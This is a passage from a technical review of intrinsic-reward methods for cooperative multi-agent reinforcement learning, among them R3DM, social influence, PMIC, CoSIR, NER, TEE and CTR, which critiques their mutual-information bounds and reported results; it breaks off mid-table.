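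The total is neither an upper nor a lower bound. R3DM multiplies the policy reward by β3, adds the dynamics reward and sums the result over all agents. It then multiplies this sum by α and adds it to the team's reward. R3DM trains the agents with QMIX, whose mixing network also receives the role vectors, as in ACORM.

### Results on StarCraft

The researchers tested R3DM on six hard or super hard SMAC maps and six SMACv2 maps, with five training runs each. They compared it with QMIX, CDS, ACORM and three other methods: CIA, which learns to tell agents apart by their contributions to the team's reward; GoMARL, which sorts agents into groups; and EMC, which rewards exploration. Their main claim is that R3DM improves final win rates by up to 20%. The paper shows learning curves but no table of final win rates, and the researchers warn that results from different versions of SMAC are not comparable.

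The table lists the maps for which they describe a specific result.

| Map | β1 | R3DM's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| corridor | 1.0 | Higher than the other methods |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 1.0 | Higher than the other methods |
| 6h_vs_8z | 0.9 | Higher than the other methods |
| terran_5_vs_5 (SMACv2) | 1.0 | Level with ACORM |
| protoss_5_vs_5 (SMACv2) | 0.5 | Level with ACORM |
| protoss_10_vs_11 (SMACv2) | 0.5 | Higher than the other methods |
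| zerg_5_vs_5 (SMACv2) | 0.2 | Higher than the other methods |
| zerg_10_vs_11 (SMACv2) | 0.2 | Higher than the other methods |

On "corridor" and "3s5z_vs_3s6z", β1 is 1, so an explicit bonus for unpredictability cannot explain the gains. It might explain the gains on SMACv2, where all three maps with a higher win rate have a β1 of 0.5 or less. It is also unclear how much R3DM gains with ten units against eleven. The introduction gives "protoss_10_vs_11" as an example of the 20% improvement, but the results section describes R3DM as only marginally more sample-efficient on the protoss and zerg maps of that size and says that no method made enough progress there.

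CDS earned less reward than R3DM on every SMACv2 map. The researchers attribute this to its incentive for all agents to follow distinct trajectories, which they say leads to fragmented behaviour. SMACv2's random unit types are another likely reason. CDS ties an output layer to each agent's index, so that layer has to suit whatever unit the agent controls, while R3DM computes roles from an agent's history, so they can follow the unit type. ACORM also computes roles from history but has no intrinsic reward, which makes it a more informative comparison for R3DM than CDS.

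The weights α, β1 and β3 take nine different combinations across the twelve maps. This fits a complaint in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration* (2026) that methods based on mutual information often add rewards that are "brittle to tune".

The R3DM paper also compares recordings of R3DM and ACORM on "3s5z_vs_3s6z". At the first step, both methods' role vectors form distinct clusters. By step 20, ACORM's agents are all attacking together, and they later lose. In the R3DM team, one unit lures three enemies away while the others split into two groups and defeat the weakened force. ACORM's agents thus had different roles but did not act on them, a problem R3DM's reward is meant to fix.

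The clusters are weak evidence of a division of labour. No agent has acted at the first step, so the clusters at that point can only reflect what the agents see at the start. *Feedback Attribution and Representation Geometry* (2026) tested this on SMACv2 by hiding each unit's type from the agents. The role clusters merged, and a simple classifier's accuracy at predicting unit type from the network's internal representation fell from about 0.74 to 0.49.

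### Horizon, number of roles and contrastive learning

The researchers varied three parts of R3DM on "3s5z_vs_3s6z", including how many steps ahead it looks. Looking two steps ahead instead of one made no significant difference, while five or ten steps made performance worse, with ten the worst. They suspect that prediction errors accumulate, partly because each model predicts from only one agent's history, without accounting for what teammates do. The "future trajectory" in the objective is therefore a single action and the observation that follows it, the same span that CDS uses. The agents still account for longer-term effects, but only because they learn to maximise the sum of future rewards.

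R3DM's final performance was statistically indistinguishable with two to eight roles, though it learned fastest with three. Hu and colleagues had found much the same for ACORM with two to five roles, except on "5m_vs_6m", where five roles for five marines did slightly worse, perhaps because each agent then had its own role. R3DM still uses five roles on that map, so its roles there can separate the agents as completely as an agent index would.

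The full R3DM method did best, but a version with the reward and without contrastive learning still did better than ACORM, which has contrastive learning but no such reward. Without contrastive learning, nothing trains the role vector to group similar agents, so it is little more than another layer of the network. Much of the benefit may therefore come from rewarding agents for reaching situations where they prefer different actions, or from extra exploration, whether or not the roles are meaningful. Testing the policy reward and the dynamics reward separately would help distinguish these explanations, but the researchers report no such test.

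The R3DM paper names its fixed number of roles as a limitation. In *GRDC*, Gao, Liang and colleagues (2026) start with a set of roles and remove those that agents seldom use. They also question inferring roles from similar behaviour, since two units can act alike without working together. GRDC therefore assigns roles using the histories of an agent and its nearby teammates, and lets agents with the same role exchange messages.

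## Rewards on the information between agents' actions: social influence and PMIC

CDS and R3DM reward agents for acting in ways that reveal an identity or a role. Mutual information can also measure how much one agent's action depends on another's. Rewards for this dependence predate CDS and are also meant to help agents cooperate. But agents' actions can reveal a lot about their identities or roles without depending on each other at all, and the reverse is also possible.

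### Difference and dependence

Suppose two agents each choose left or right. The table gives the probability of each joint action for four teams, with agent 1's choice first. It also gives the two kinds of information in nats.

| Team | Left, left | Left, right | Right, left | Right, right | Between action and identity | Between the two actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 always goes left, agent 2 always right | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0 |
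| Both follow the same coin | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Agent 1 follows a coin, agent 2 does the opposite | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Both always go left | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first team, agent 1 always goes left and agent 2 always goes right. An action therefore identifies the agent that took it, but an observer learns nothing new about agent 2's action by seeing agent 1's. In the second team, the agents always match, so seeing one agent's action gives one bit (ln 2 = 0.693 nats) of information about the other's. However, an action doesn't identify the agent that took it. In the third team, the agents always take different actions, but a single action still doesn't identify the agent because each goes left half the time.

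The fourth team is perfectly coordinated but has no information between its agents' actions and no identity information. Both agents' actions are certain in advance, so observing one can't reduce uncertainty about the other. Information between actions requires the actions to vary, whereas identity information is highest when each agent is predictable. With two agents and two actions, the two kinds of information never add up to more than ln 2, or 0.693 nats. With more actions, a team can have a lot of both. If agent 1 chooses between A and B, agent 2 chooses between C and D, and a single coin flip determines both choices, the team has 0.693 nats of each.

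If agents act at the same moment and each uses only its own history, their actions are independent given all the histories. For one agent's action to affect a teammate's, the teammate has to see that action or receive a message about it.

### Social influence

In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) rewarded agents for changing what other agents do. The agents have separate weights and rewards, so they are not a team in the sense used so far, but they all get more reward if they cooperate.

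Suppose agent k takes action a_k, and agent j sees it before choosing its own action a_j. Let s_j be everything else that j's choice depends on, including its memory. The algorithm replaces a_k with other actions that k could have taken, called counterfactual actions, and computes j's response to each. The average of these responses is j's marginal policy:

p(a_j|s_j) = Σ p(a_j|ã_k,s_j) p(ã_k|s_j),

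where the sum runs over k's possible actions ã_k. The influence reward for agent k compares j's actual policy with this average and adds up the results over all the agents that k can influence:

c_k = Σ_j KL(p(·|a_k,s_j)‖p(·|s_j)).

Agent k then learns from a weighted sum of its own task reward and c_k.

For a single teammate, averaging the KL divergence over k's actions gives

Σ p(a_k|s_j) KL(p(·|a_k,s_j)‖p(·|s_j)) = I(a_k;a_j|s_j).

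Mutual information is the average divergence of the conditional distributions from their mean, so the expected reward is the mutual information between the two actions.

Suppose agent j copies agent k's direction 90% of the time. If k goes left and right equally often, j's marginal policy is also even, and k earns 0.368 nats for either action. If k goes left 90% of the time, j goes left 82% of the time. Agent k then earns only 0.025 nats for going left but 1.238 for going right, and its average reward falls to 0.146. The reward is higher for less likely actions. If k always went left, it would earn nothing, even though j would respond strongly if k changed direction.

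### Two ways to know how another agent would respond

In the basic version, the algorithm has access to j's policy during training, so it can evaluate j's response to any action directly. It needs no variational bound, and the only approximation comes from sampling the counterfactual actions. But j must see k's action before choosing its own. To avoid circular influence, Jaques and colleagues divide the agents into influencers, which act first, and others that respond. They also condition on the responding agent's observation and memory, because otherwise two agents that react to the same event could appear to influence each other.

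In another version, each agent learns a model of the others from their observed actions. The model predicts agent j's action at the next step from agent k's current observation and action. Agents can then influence each other, because influence acts across time steps. No agent needs access to another's policy, but the model has to capture both j's behaviour and how the environment changes between steps.

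Both distributions in the reward come from the same learned model, so the result is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true value. In the example with even choices, the true value is 0.368 nats, but a model that predicts copying 99% of the time gives 0.637, and one that predicts it 70% of the time gives 0.082. The reward can even be positive when there is no influence. Jaques and colleagues limit these errors by rewarding an agent only for influencing agents it can see, because its predictions about them are more accurate. They acknowledge that this may also encourage agents to stay close together.

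They tried other measures besides the KL divergence and report that the choice made little difference. In the basic version, the best setting used the Jensen–Shannon divergence for one game and the log ratio for the single action that the other agent took for the other game. Of these two, only the log ratio averages to the mutual information.

*Settling Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordinated Exploration by Novelty Sharing* (Jiang, Ding and Lu, 2024) introduces MACE, which also uses a log ratio for single actions. MACE multiplies this ratio by the novelty of what the teammate later observes, so influence is rewarded more when it helps the teammate explore.

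### Cleanup and Harvest

The main tests used two games with five agents, in which an agent gets a reward of 1 for each apple it collects. In Cleanup, apples grow only if agents clean a river, and an agent can't collect apples while it is cleaning. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when more of them remain nearby, so agents that pick too many destroy the supply. In both games, an agent can gain by leaving the cleaning or restraint to others.

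In both games, agents with the basic influence reward eventually collected more in total than agents trained with A3C, a standard actor-critic method. They also did better than agents that could see one another's actions but received no influence reward, so the advantage didn't come only from seeing those actions. In Harvest, neither comparison group learned much. The results are averages over five training runs at each method's best settings.

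A recording from Cleanup, where the best setting had a single influencer, shows how influence can arise. The influencer learned to move only when it was going after an apple, and otherwise stood still. Another agent, which couldn't see the apple, could infer from the movement that there was one and change its plans. The influencer's behaviour may have been quite predictable from its own observations, but it still carried information because the other agent saw less.

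Jaques and colleagues also let agents send each other symbols, and applied the influence reward to the choice of symbol. The agents receiving the symbols learned their actions from the task reward alone, so they had no reason to react to useless messages. The influence reward again led to higher collective reward for most of training. In Cleanup, the best setting trained the choice of symbols on influence alone, with no task reward. Across 100 combinations of settings and random seeds, agents that were influenced more tended to earn more themselves, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. This suggests that the messages were useful, though agents that learn well for other reasons might also make better use of messages.

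The version with learned models also beat its comparison groups. Agents with the influence reward earned higher collective rewards than the previous bests of 275 in Cleanup and 750 in Harvest. The method behind those earlier results let agents see one another's rewards, which the influence method does not require.

Jaques and colleagues note, however, that an agent may be able to influence another in a non-cooperative way. For instance, an agent could earn the reward by repeatedly blocking a corridor and forcing others to turn back. The argument about ignoring useless messages doesn't apply here, because the others can't ignore an obstacle.

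### Strong dependence with poor results

In *PMIC*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2022) show that the problem can remain even when all agents share one reward. In their game, Wildlife Rescue, two agents choose among three animals. The team earns 11 if both go to animal A, 7 if both go to B and 5 if both go to C. If one goes to A and the other to B, the team loses 30. An agent that goes to C never risks a loss, so agents can easily settle on C.

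A reward for dependence between the agents' choices does not indicate which animal is best. If both agents use the same coin flip to choose between B and C, their choices share 0.693 nats of information and they earn 6 on average. They earn 11 if they both always go to A, although their choices then share no information.

Li, Tang and colleagues tested two methods that only maximise information. SIC maximises the information between a shared random code and the team's behaviour, and VM3-AC maximises the information between pairs of agents' actions. Over ten training runs, both were more likely than PMIC to end in one of the worse outcomes. Each method's measure of correlation could be higher when the agents rescued B or C than when they rescued A.

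### Raising information in good episodes and lowering it in bad ones

PMIC makes the bonus depend on the team's success by sorting past episodes into two memories. An episode enters the positive memory if its return, the total task reward, is higher than both the recent average and the lowest return already stored there. Once that memory is full, new episodes replace the worst ones. All other episodes go into the negative memory, which discards the oldest first. PMIC then rewards agents for information estimated from the positive memory and penalises them for information estimated from the negative memory.

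PMIC uses the mutual information I(s;u) between the global state s and the team's joint action u, rather than between the actions of pairs of agents. Li, Tang and colleagues chose it because the number of pairs grows quickly with team size, and because methods like SIC need a shared code even after training. I(s;u) is high when the joint action varies a lot but can be predicted from the state.

The PMIC paper argues that I(s;u), the mutual information between the state and the agents' joint action, also captures how agents' actions depend on one another. Its reason is that I(s;u) contains the term H(u_−i|u_i,s), the remaining uncertainty about the other agents' actions once the state and agent i's action are known. But in the paper's model, each agent acts on its own observation, which the state determines, so once the state is known, agent i's action gives no further information about the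 others' actions. For example, if the state contains two separate coins and each agent follows its own coin, I(s;u) is 2 ln 2 = 1.386 nats, although the agents' actions are independent. PMIC measures how consistently the team responds to its situation, which can help coordination but doesn't show that agents influence one another.

PMIC adds the following to the team's reward at each step:

α I_MINE(s;u) − β I_CLUB(s;u).

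MINE is meant to provide a lower bound, estimated from the positive memory, and CLUB an upper bound, estimated from the negative memory. PMIC raises the lower bound and lowers the upper one, so in principle each gives a guarantee in the intended direction, unlike the upper bound that CDS tries to raise. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2020) argue for an upper bound in *CLUB* because pushing a lower bound down might only make it a worse estimate.

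MINE trains a network T(s,u) to give high scores to states and actions that occurred together, and low scores to pairs made by combining states and actions from different moments. The main formula in *MINE* (2018) is

E_joint[T] − log E_shuffled[exp(T)].

This is a lower bound for any T and equals the mutual information for the best one. The PMIC paper uses the name MINE for a different formula,

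E_joint[−log(1 + exp(−T))] − E_shuffled[log(1 + exp(T))].

This is the Jensen–Shannon estimator that Hjelm, Fedorov and colleagues used in *Learning deep representations by mutual information estimation and maximization* (2018). They preferred it to the original because it is more stable and they did not need the exact value of the mutual information they were increasing. Both terms of the formula are always negative, so it is only trivially a lower bound on mutual information, which is never negative. With the best T, it equals −1.386 when state and action are independent, and it approaches zero as real state–action pairs become easier to distinguish from shuffled ones.

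*Connecting Jensen–Shannon and Kullback-Leibler Divergences* (Dorent, Golland and Wells, 2025) later showed how to convert such a value into a meaningful lower bound. The bound always increases with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, so raising the value of PMIC's formula does raise a guaranteed minimum for the information. This gives PMIC a justification that its original paper lacks, but only for the behaviour in the data used to calculate the averages.

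CLUB compares how well the state predicts the action actually taken with how well it predicts actions from other moments:

E_joint[log p(u|s)] − E_shuffled[log p(u|s)].

CLUB gives an upper bound on the information when it uses the true p(u|s). The exact information subtracts E[log p(u)], where p(u) is the average of p(u|s) over states. CLUB instead averages log p(u|s), and because the average of the logarithms is never larger than the logarithm of the average, it never subtracts more than the exact formula does. But PMIC has to learn p(u|s), and Cheng and colleagues state that the upper bound is then no longer guaranteed. It still holds if the learned distribution is closer in KL divergence to the distribution of true pairs than to that of shuffled pairs.

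The differences are easiest to see with a fair coin as the state and a joint action that matches it 90% of the time.

| Quantity | Nats |
|---|---|
| True information | 0.368 |
| Original MINE formula, best network | 0.368 |
| Formula used in PMIC, best network | −1.183 |
| The same value after Dorent and colleagues' conversion | 0.307 |
| CLUB with the true 90% | 0.879 |
| CLUB with a learned 70% instead of 90% | 0.339 |

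In the last row, an underconfident model has turned the upper bound into an underestimate.

The reward departs further from the theory because PMIC trains the estimators on the two memories but applies them to the agents' current behaviour. Li, Tang and colleagues explain that the MINE estimate is high only for behaviour that resembles the good episodes. The reward therefore encourages agents to repeat past successes and avoid past failures more than it measures the current policy's information. In one test, they trained the MINE network only on episodes in which both agents caught animal C, and new agents that received its reward learned to catch C. When they trained it on episodes with A instead, the new agents quickly learned to catch A.

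### PMIC's results

The researchers added PMIC to several learning algorithms. On six tasks with simple moving particles, it got higher rewards than all the methods they compared it with over ten training runs. When 24 agents chased prey, only those trained with PMIC or VM3-AC learned to work together, and VM3-AC took three times as long. PMIC also did better on two versions of a simulated running robot, whose joints were divided between two agents in one version and among six in the other. On six StarCraft maps, it learned faster and reached higher win rates than RODE, the role-based method it extended.

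Removing either the reward for good episodes or the penalty for bad ones slowed learning and worsened final performance. Mixing all episodes in one memory also hurt performance. In another test, the researchers switched on the penalty after agents had settled on a less valuable animal, and the agents' reward gradually rose. Replacing MINE with an ordinary estimator of mutual information changed little. Most of the benefit seems to come from separating good episodes from bad ones, and less from the particular lower bound.

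The weights needed tuning for each task. On the particle tasks the chosen α ranged from 0.0001 to 0.1, and performance fell when α was too high or too low. The researchers also give no theoretical guarantee that PMIC finds the best policy. Sorting by return helps only if the team occasionally succeeds, even by chance, because otherwise it has nothing better to repeat.

*MAGIC* (2026) ties influence to the team's success for each action. It uses a learned model to predict what would have happened to an agent's teammates over several steps if the agent had acted differently. It filters the resulting influence estimate by the team's advantage, an estimate of how much better than expected the team is doing on its actual task, before adding it to the reward. *Focusing Influence Mechanism for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead concentrates the agents' influence on key parts of the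 state.

### Information rewards for language-model teams

In *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) reward language models for messages that help teammates find the right answer. Their method, CoSIR, trains models on a task small enough that they can compute the value of each message without a learned bound.

Two to four agents have to choose the best of four options. Each option has five ratings of −1, 0 or +1, and the best option has the highest total. Each agent sees only part of the table, and they discuss it in ordinary language. Let K_i be the ratings that agent i has seen or received, and y* the best option. The team's surprisal is

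Φ = −Σ_i log₂ P(y*|K_i).

A message's value is the amount by which it reduces Φ, so a message that tells teammates only what they already know has zero value. If a rating raises the probability of the correct option from 1/4 to 1/2 for each of two teammates, its value is two bits, or 1.386 nats.

The environment generates the table, so it knows the correct option and which ratings each agent started with. To find P(y*|K_i), it starts with all tables that have a single best option, treats them as equally likely, and keeps those that match K_i. There are about 3.5 billion ways to fill in the twenty ratings, but the environment can compute the exact probability without listing them all by working through the possible totals step by step. A language model and a set of rules extract the ratings from each message, but neither estimates what those ratings are worth.

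Averaged over the possible tables, the value to one listener of learning a particular rating is the mutual information between that rating and the best option, given what the listener already knows. The value in a single case can be negative, since revealing the best option's one poor rating, for example, may temporarily make that option look worse. Chen and colleagues therefore don't penalise agents for the information in well-supported statements. They also give no positive information reward for false statements or lucky guesses, and they penalise invented ratings. With these changes the reward no longer averages exactly to mutual information, but an agent can't earn it just by provoking a reaction.

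Agents also earn rewards for asking useful questions and for applying what they have learned to their own answers. Chen and colleagues trained three models this way and tested them on seven other collaboration tasks. The table gives total scores out of 700. "Outcome reward" refers to models trained in the same environment with a reward for the team's final result instead of the information rewards.

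| Model | Before training | Outcome reward | CoSIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 352.6 | 363.7 | 384.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 333.2 | 334.9 | 357.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B-it | 208.0 | 211.1 | 235.9 |

CoSIR improved the average score of every model on every task. On HiddenBench, where agents have to pool private facts to reach a decision, Qwen3-8B's score rose from 64.2% to 75.0%, and the share of private facts it disclosed rose from 68.5% to 74.3%. In conversations from three of the tasks, the three models ignored teammates' input 22.8% of the time, down from 26.3%, but withheld information about as often as before. The comparison with the outcome reward doesn't isolate the value of measuring information, because CoSIR also gives feedback on individual parts of a message and on each agent's private answers.

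Chen and colleagues note that more open-ended tasks would need another way to value messages, because the full facts are usually unavailable. *Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough* (2026) uses a rough substitute that assigns a surprisal of 0.5, 3 or 6 bits depending on whether the agent receiving a message gets its task fully right, partly right or wrong. It then compares the surprisal with and without the message. Estimated gains were high both where communication helped and where it did harm, so the paper also subtracts a penalty for the exchange itself.

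## Why identity rewards can hold back exploration: NER, TEE and WCD

Several papers since 2023 argue that rewards for revealing identity can hold back exploration by keeping agents in places where they are already recognisable. These rewards are meant to help a team explore, because agents that behave differently should reach more of the environment. The papers differ on the cause and propose different remedies.

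### Returning to places already explored

One explanation comes from *Never Explore Repeatedly in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, whose first author, Chenghao Li, also led the work on CDS. It introduces NER, a method meant to prevent "revisitation", in which agents explore one area, move on to another and later explore the first again as if it were new.

The formal definition of revisitation uses the distribution of joint observations, or how often the team sees each combination of individual observations. Revisitation occurs if the current distribution is within δ of an earlier one, but a distribution in between was more than δ away from the current one. The researchers use the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Since δ can be any positive number, almost any back-and-forth movement counts as revisitation for some δ. The researchers report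 that NER avoids revisitation in their maze when δ is 2 or more. But the standard distance never exceeds 1, so unless they rescaled it, every method would avoid revisitation at those values of δ.

The comparisons between stages of training are more informative. After 500,000 steps, MAVEN's agents saw much the same things as they had after 100,000. With CDS, only the distribution of observations at 700,000 steps differed much from the others. With NER, the distance from earlier distributions tended to grow until training converged.

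The researchers attribute the problem to the networks that estimate the reward. When agents leave an area, CDS's two observation predictors adapt to the new data, and their predictions for the old area get worse. Errors in the predictor that does not receive the agent's identity raise the reward, which can draw agents back to the old area.

However, errors in the other predictor lower the reward. If forgetting raises both predictors' errors equally, the reward rises only when β1 is below 1. The researchers set β1 to 0.5 in the maze and in football but to 2 in StarCraft, where equal forgetting would lower the reward in old areas. They show where the agents went but not how the predictors' errors changed, so they leave this part of the diagnosis untested.

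### How NER scales the reward

NER keeps the reward that Li and colleagues designed for CDS and multiplies it by a factor α, which is small in familiar situations and large in unfamiliar ones. To calculate α, NER compares the team's joint observation o with earlier ones, o_j:

α = 1 / (√(Σ K(o,o_j)) + 0.001), where K(o,o_j) = 0.001 / (d² + 0.001).

Here d is the Euclidean distance between the two observations. K is 1 when they are identical and falls quickly as d grows. The earlier observations come from a memory that NER adds to every ten episodes and never deletes from. NER calculates α without a network, so earlier observations are not forgotten when the agents move on to new ones.

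The sum should run over the ten nearest neighbours in the memory. The factor α is 0.32 if all ten are identical to o, and 9.9, about 31 times as large, if all ten are at a distance of 1. But searching a large memory is slow, so NER instead uses ten observations drawn at random. If 1% of the memory matches the current observation, a random draw of ten misses every match 90% of the time, and NER treats the situation as new. A full search would find ten matches in any memory of 1,000 or more. The factor therefore measures how common a situation has been, and hardly distinguishes a rare situation from one the team has never seen.

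Also, multiplying the reward encourages exploration only when the reward is positive. CDS's reward can be negative when β1 is 2, and a large α then lowers the agents' reward further in unfamiliar situations. Adding a separate novelty bonus would avoid this problem.

### Mazes, football and sparse rewards

The maze is a grid of 6 by 12 cells. Two agents start in the centre and have 50 steps to reach two different corners at the same time. Each sees its own coordinates and its teammate's. The team earns 100 for success and nothing otherwise, so the agents have no reward to learn from until they have succeeded once. Only NER reached a reward of 100, while QMIX, QPLEX, CDS and MAVEN all failed to. Maps of the agents' positions over 1.5 million steps show that CDS and MAVEN agents stayed near the start, while NER agents went further out.

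The football experiments used three exercises, with two, three and four learning agents, and tested each against fixed opponents, which behaved the same way in every episode, and against opponents whose behaviour varied. With varying opponents, NER reached a clearly higher win rate than the other methods in all three exercises. With fixed opponents, it did best in the easiest and hardest exercises. In the exercise with three attackers, it learned quickly, but its success rate dropped suddenly in the middle of training before recovering to nearly 100%.

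The researchers have a plausible explanation for this drop. The ball starts near the middle player, who can pass to either side. The two routes are equally good, so a team that has mastered one gains nothing by learning the other, but NER keeps rewarding it for trying. The researchers describe this as a limitation.

In the StarCraft tests, the team gets a reward of 100 for a win and nothing for damage or kills. NER did better than CDS on all three maps. On "2m_vs_1z", where two marines fight one zealot, CDS didn't find a winning strategy, although MAVEN did well.

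All of these results come from three training runs. CDS and NER used the same reward weights and calculated training targets the same way, so the comparison is fairly well controlled. It shows that scaling helps, but it doesn't show that the identity reward helps. The tests do not include a plain novelty bonus, which might have led the agents to the corners of the maze on its own.

### What an unfamiliar trajectory earns

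Li and Zhu (2025), in *Toward Efficient Multi-Agent Exploration with Trajectory Entropy Maximization*, find a problem in the reward itself, even if the networks forget nothing. They consider the classifier bound, used as a reward for a trajectory:

log q(id|τ) + log n.

If the classifier is certain of the correct agent on a familiar trajectory, the reward for n agents is log n, or 1.386 for four. They argue that on a new trajectory, q(id|τ) tends to zero and the reward tends to minus infinity. Agents would therefore strongly prefer familiar trajectories.

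The second half of this argument does not apply to an ordinary classifier, whose probabilities for the n agents add up to one and so cannot all be close to zero. If the classifier cannot identify which agent produced a trajectory, it should give each agent a probability of about 1/n, which makes the reward about zero. Li and Zhu get a reward of minus infinity by adding a "background" class, which receives all the probability when a trajectory is new. EOI, CDS and the other methods described so far have no such class.

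Neural networks are often confident about inputs unlike those they trained on, so the reward on a new trajectory need not be exactly zero. With four agents, the reward is about −3.2 if the classifier gives the correct agent a probability q of 0.01, and close to 1.386 if q is close to 1. But the average of log q over the n agents cannot exceed −log n, so the expected reward for a new trajectory is at most zero if each agent is equally likely to be the one that tries it.

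In a paper on robots, Yang and colleagues analyse the conflict formally and also arrive at a reward of zero. Their robot learns K behaviour patterns, which correspond to the n agents. In a state the robot has never visited, the classifier gives each pattern its prior probability of 1/K, so the reward is about zero. In a familiar state that clearly indicates one pattern, the reward is log K. Moving from the familiar state to the new one immediately lowers the weighted bonus by β log K, where β is the bonus's weight, while the task's reward stays the same until the robot succeeds. For large enough β, each small update to the policy therefore pushes the robot away from new states.

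How much this matters depends on the task's reward. Suppose a team of four uses β = 0.1, and one agent must cross unfamiliar ground for ten steps to reach a goal worth 100. The agent loses at most 0.1 × 10 × ln 4 = 1.4 by making the trip, so the trip is worthwhile if it succeeds more than 1.4% of the time. But until it first succeeds, the agent experiences only the loss.

Moving to an unknown place lowers an agent's reward only if the agent was recognisable in the place it left. A familiar place that all the agents visit equally often earns them about zero, the same as an unknown one. This is why EOI could draw agents out of a crowded room in Pac-Men. The reward discourages an agent from leaving its own territory, which is a problem if the team has divided up the easy part of the map before finding the rest.

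Yang and colleagues extend the argument to rewards based on predicting states, the type CDS uses for observations. These rewards favour states that are rare under the current policy but still easy to predict. Because the predictor has trained only on visited states, the states that best meet both conditions are small variations on familiar ones. Yang and colleagues call these "novel but easy" states.

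Their solution confines diversity to successful trajectories. It sorts human demonstrations into three patterns, trains a policy to imitate each, and then improves all three policies using only the task's reward. The resulting robot data was more varied than data from ordinary reinforcement learning, with an average distance between trajectories of 26.4 compared with 10.5. When they used it to train OpenVLA, a model that controls robots from images and instructions, average success on new tasks rose from 9.4% to 16.7%. These results support the solution, but they don't measure the conflict, because no robot was trained on the combined reward they criticise. The method also needs successful demonstrations, which a team learning from scratch does not have.

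### CTR: separating agents inside the network

A year before TEE, the same group tried doing without an identity reward. Li, Zhu and colleagues, in *Learning Distinguishable Trajectory Representation with Contrastive Loss* (2024), introduced CTR, which changes how the agents' shared network represents their histories. The network turns agent a's history into a vector c_a, from which it calculates the action values. Each agent also has a learned identity vector d_a. CTR starts from the contrastive loss

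L = −E[log exp(c_a·d_a) / Σ_b exp(c_b·d_a)],

where b runs over all the agents. The loss falls when d_a is more similar to agent a's own history vector than to its teammates' vectors. CTR adds a multiple of this kind of loss to QMIX's ordinary training loss and leaves the reward alone, so agents pay no direct penalty for trying something new.

Li, Zhu and colleagues present log n − L as a lower bound on the mutual information between the history vectors and the identity vectors. The usual proof requires the comparison vectors to be random draws from the whole team, but here there is exactly one from each agent, which makes the matching easier. Suppose two agents go left with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and their vectors reveal only this action. The true information is 0.368 nats, but the best value of log n − L is 0.514, so the bound fails. CTR trains with a version that compares every history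 vector with every identity vector at once, and its best value in this example is 0.368, which matches the true information.

CTR does not give the shared network the agents' indices. Two agents with identical histories therefore have identical vectors, and the loss can separate them only after they have seen or done something different. Different vectors do not guarantee different actions, because the layers that follow may ignore the difference. Even so, agents trained with CTR spread out to all the rooms in Pac-Men. CTR also beat EOI, MAVEN and a fully shared version of CDS in Pac-Men and on the researchers' StarCraft maps. In an ablation, replacing the learned identity vectors with fixed ones lowered performance to about that of QMIX. Li, Zhu and colleagues leave open how to adjust the amount of diversity automatically.

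### TEE: a reward for distance between teammates

TEE, the method in Li and Zhu's paper on trajectory entropy, trains a separate encoder with the simple contrastive loss above and then rewards agents for being far apart in the space of history vectors. Agent a receives

r_a = log(1 + (1/k) Σ_j ‖c_a − c_j‖ⁿ),

where the sum runs over its k nearest neighbours. The formula is adapted from a standard way of estimating entropy without modelling a distribution. If samples lie far from their nearest neighbours, the distribution they came from must be spread out.

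In TEE, the samples are the current vectors of the n agents, so an agent's neighbours are its teammates at that moment. In Pac-Men, k is 3 and there are four agents, so each agent is compared with all three of its teammates. The reward does not depend on where the agents have been in earlier episodes. If the four agents go to the same four rooms every time, they can keep earning the same reward. TEE therefore rewards spread within the team, while NER gives more reward for situations that are new to the team. Spreading out can still help a team discover things, because the agents cover more ground at once.

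The exponent also differs from the standard estimator, which uses the number of dimensions of the space. TEE uses the number of agents. This makes the reward change abruptly around a distance of 1, particularly in large teams:

| Distance from every neighbour | Reward with 4 agents | Reward with 20 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.000001 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 2.83 | 13.86 |

So the result is better understood as a reward for distance than as an estimate of entropy. It is never negative, which removes the large penalties that a log probability can give. But the distances depend on an encoder that has learned to tell the agents apart using their past trajectories. The encoder may separate them well in familiar places and poorly in new ones, so the agents would still earn more by staying where they have already been. Training can also move two vectors further apart without any change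 in the agents' behaviour, which raises the reward much as sharpening the classifier does in EOI.

TEE passes the bonuses to QMIX's agents through a second network, as EOI does. Li and Zhu apply the same entropy idea in a related method, CTEM.

### How TEE performed

In Li and Zhu's Pac-Men maze, the four outer rooms are 3, 6, 6 and 10 steps from the centre, and agents can see only the shortest path at the start. TEE's agents each went to a different room. EOI and the fully shared version of CDS did better than QMIX but much worse than TEE, and Li and Zhu suspect that the EOI and CDS agents never found the most distant room. On the randomised StarCraft maps, plots of agents' positions show that those trained with the mutual-information methods stayed in parts of the battlefield, while TEE's agents moved over all of it.

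To check whether more random behaviour would do as well as TEE, Li and Zhu raised the share of random actions in QMIX from 5% to 12%. QMIX's win rate rose from 0.57 to 0.65 on "corridor", compared with 0.90 for TEE, and from 0.36 to 0.45 on "3s5z_vs_3s6z", compared with 0.87 for TEE.

Li and Zhu also changed parts of TEE on three StarCraft maps. Using only the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour, instead of the average over k neighbours, lowered performance and made it vary more. Choosing neighbours at random also lowered performance, though both versions still beat QMIX. Performance also fell when the encoder had fixed random weights and when it was trained to predict the agent's identity. They attribute the second drop to fixed identities tying trajectories too closely to agents. But the contrastive loss uses the same identity labels, so the difference comes from how the encoder arranges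 the agents, not from whether it is given their identities. Removing the encoder's memory of earlier observations made little difference on two of the maps but caused a large drop on "corridor".

A reward for distance might be expected to hurt in battles where all the units should shoot the same enemy. Li and Zhu tested this on four maps where each side has only marines:

| Map | QMIX win rate | TEE with QMIX win rate |
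|---|---|---|
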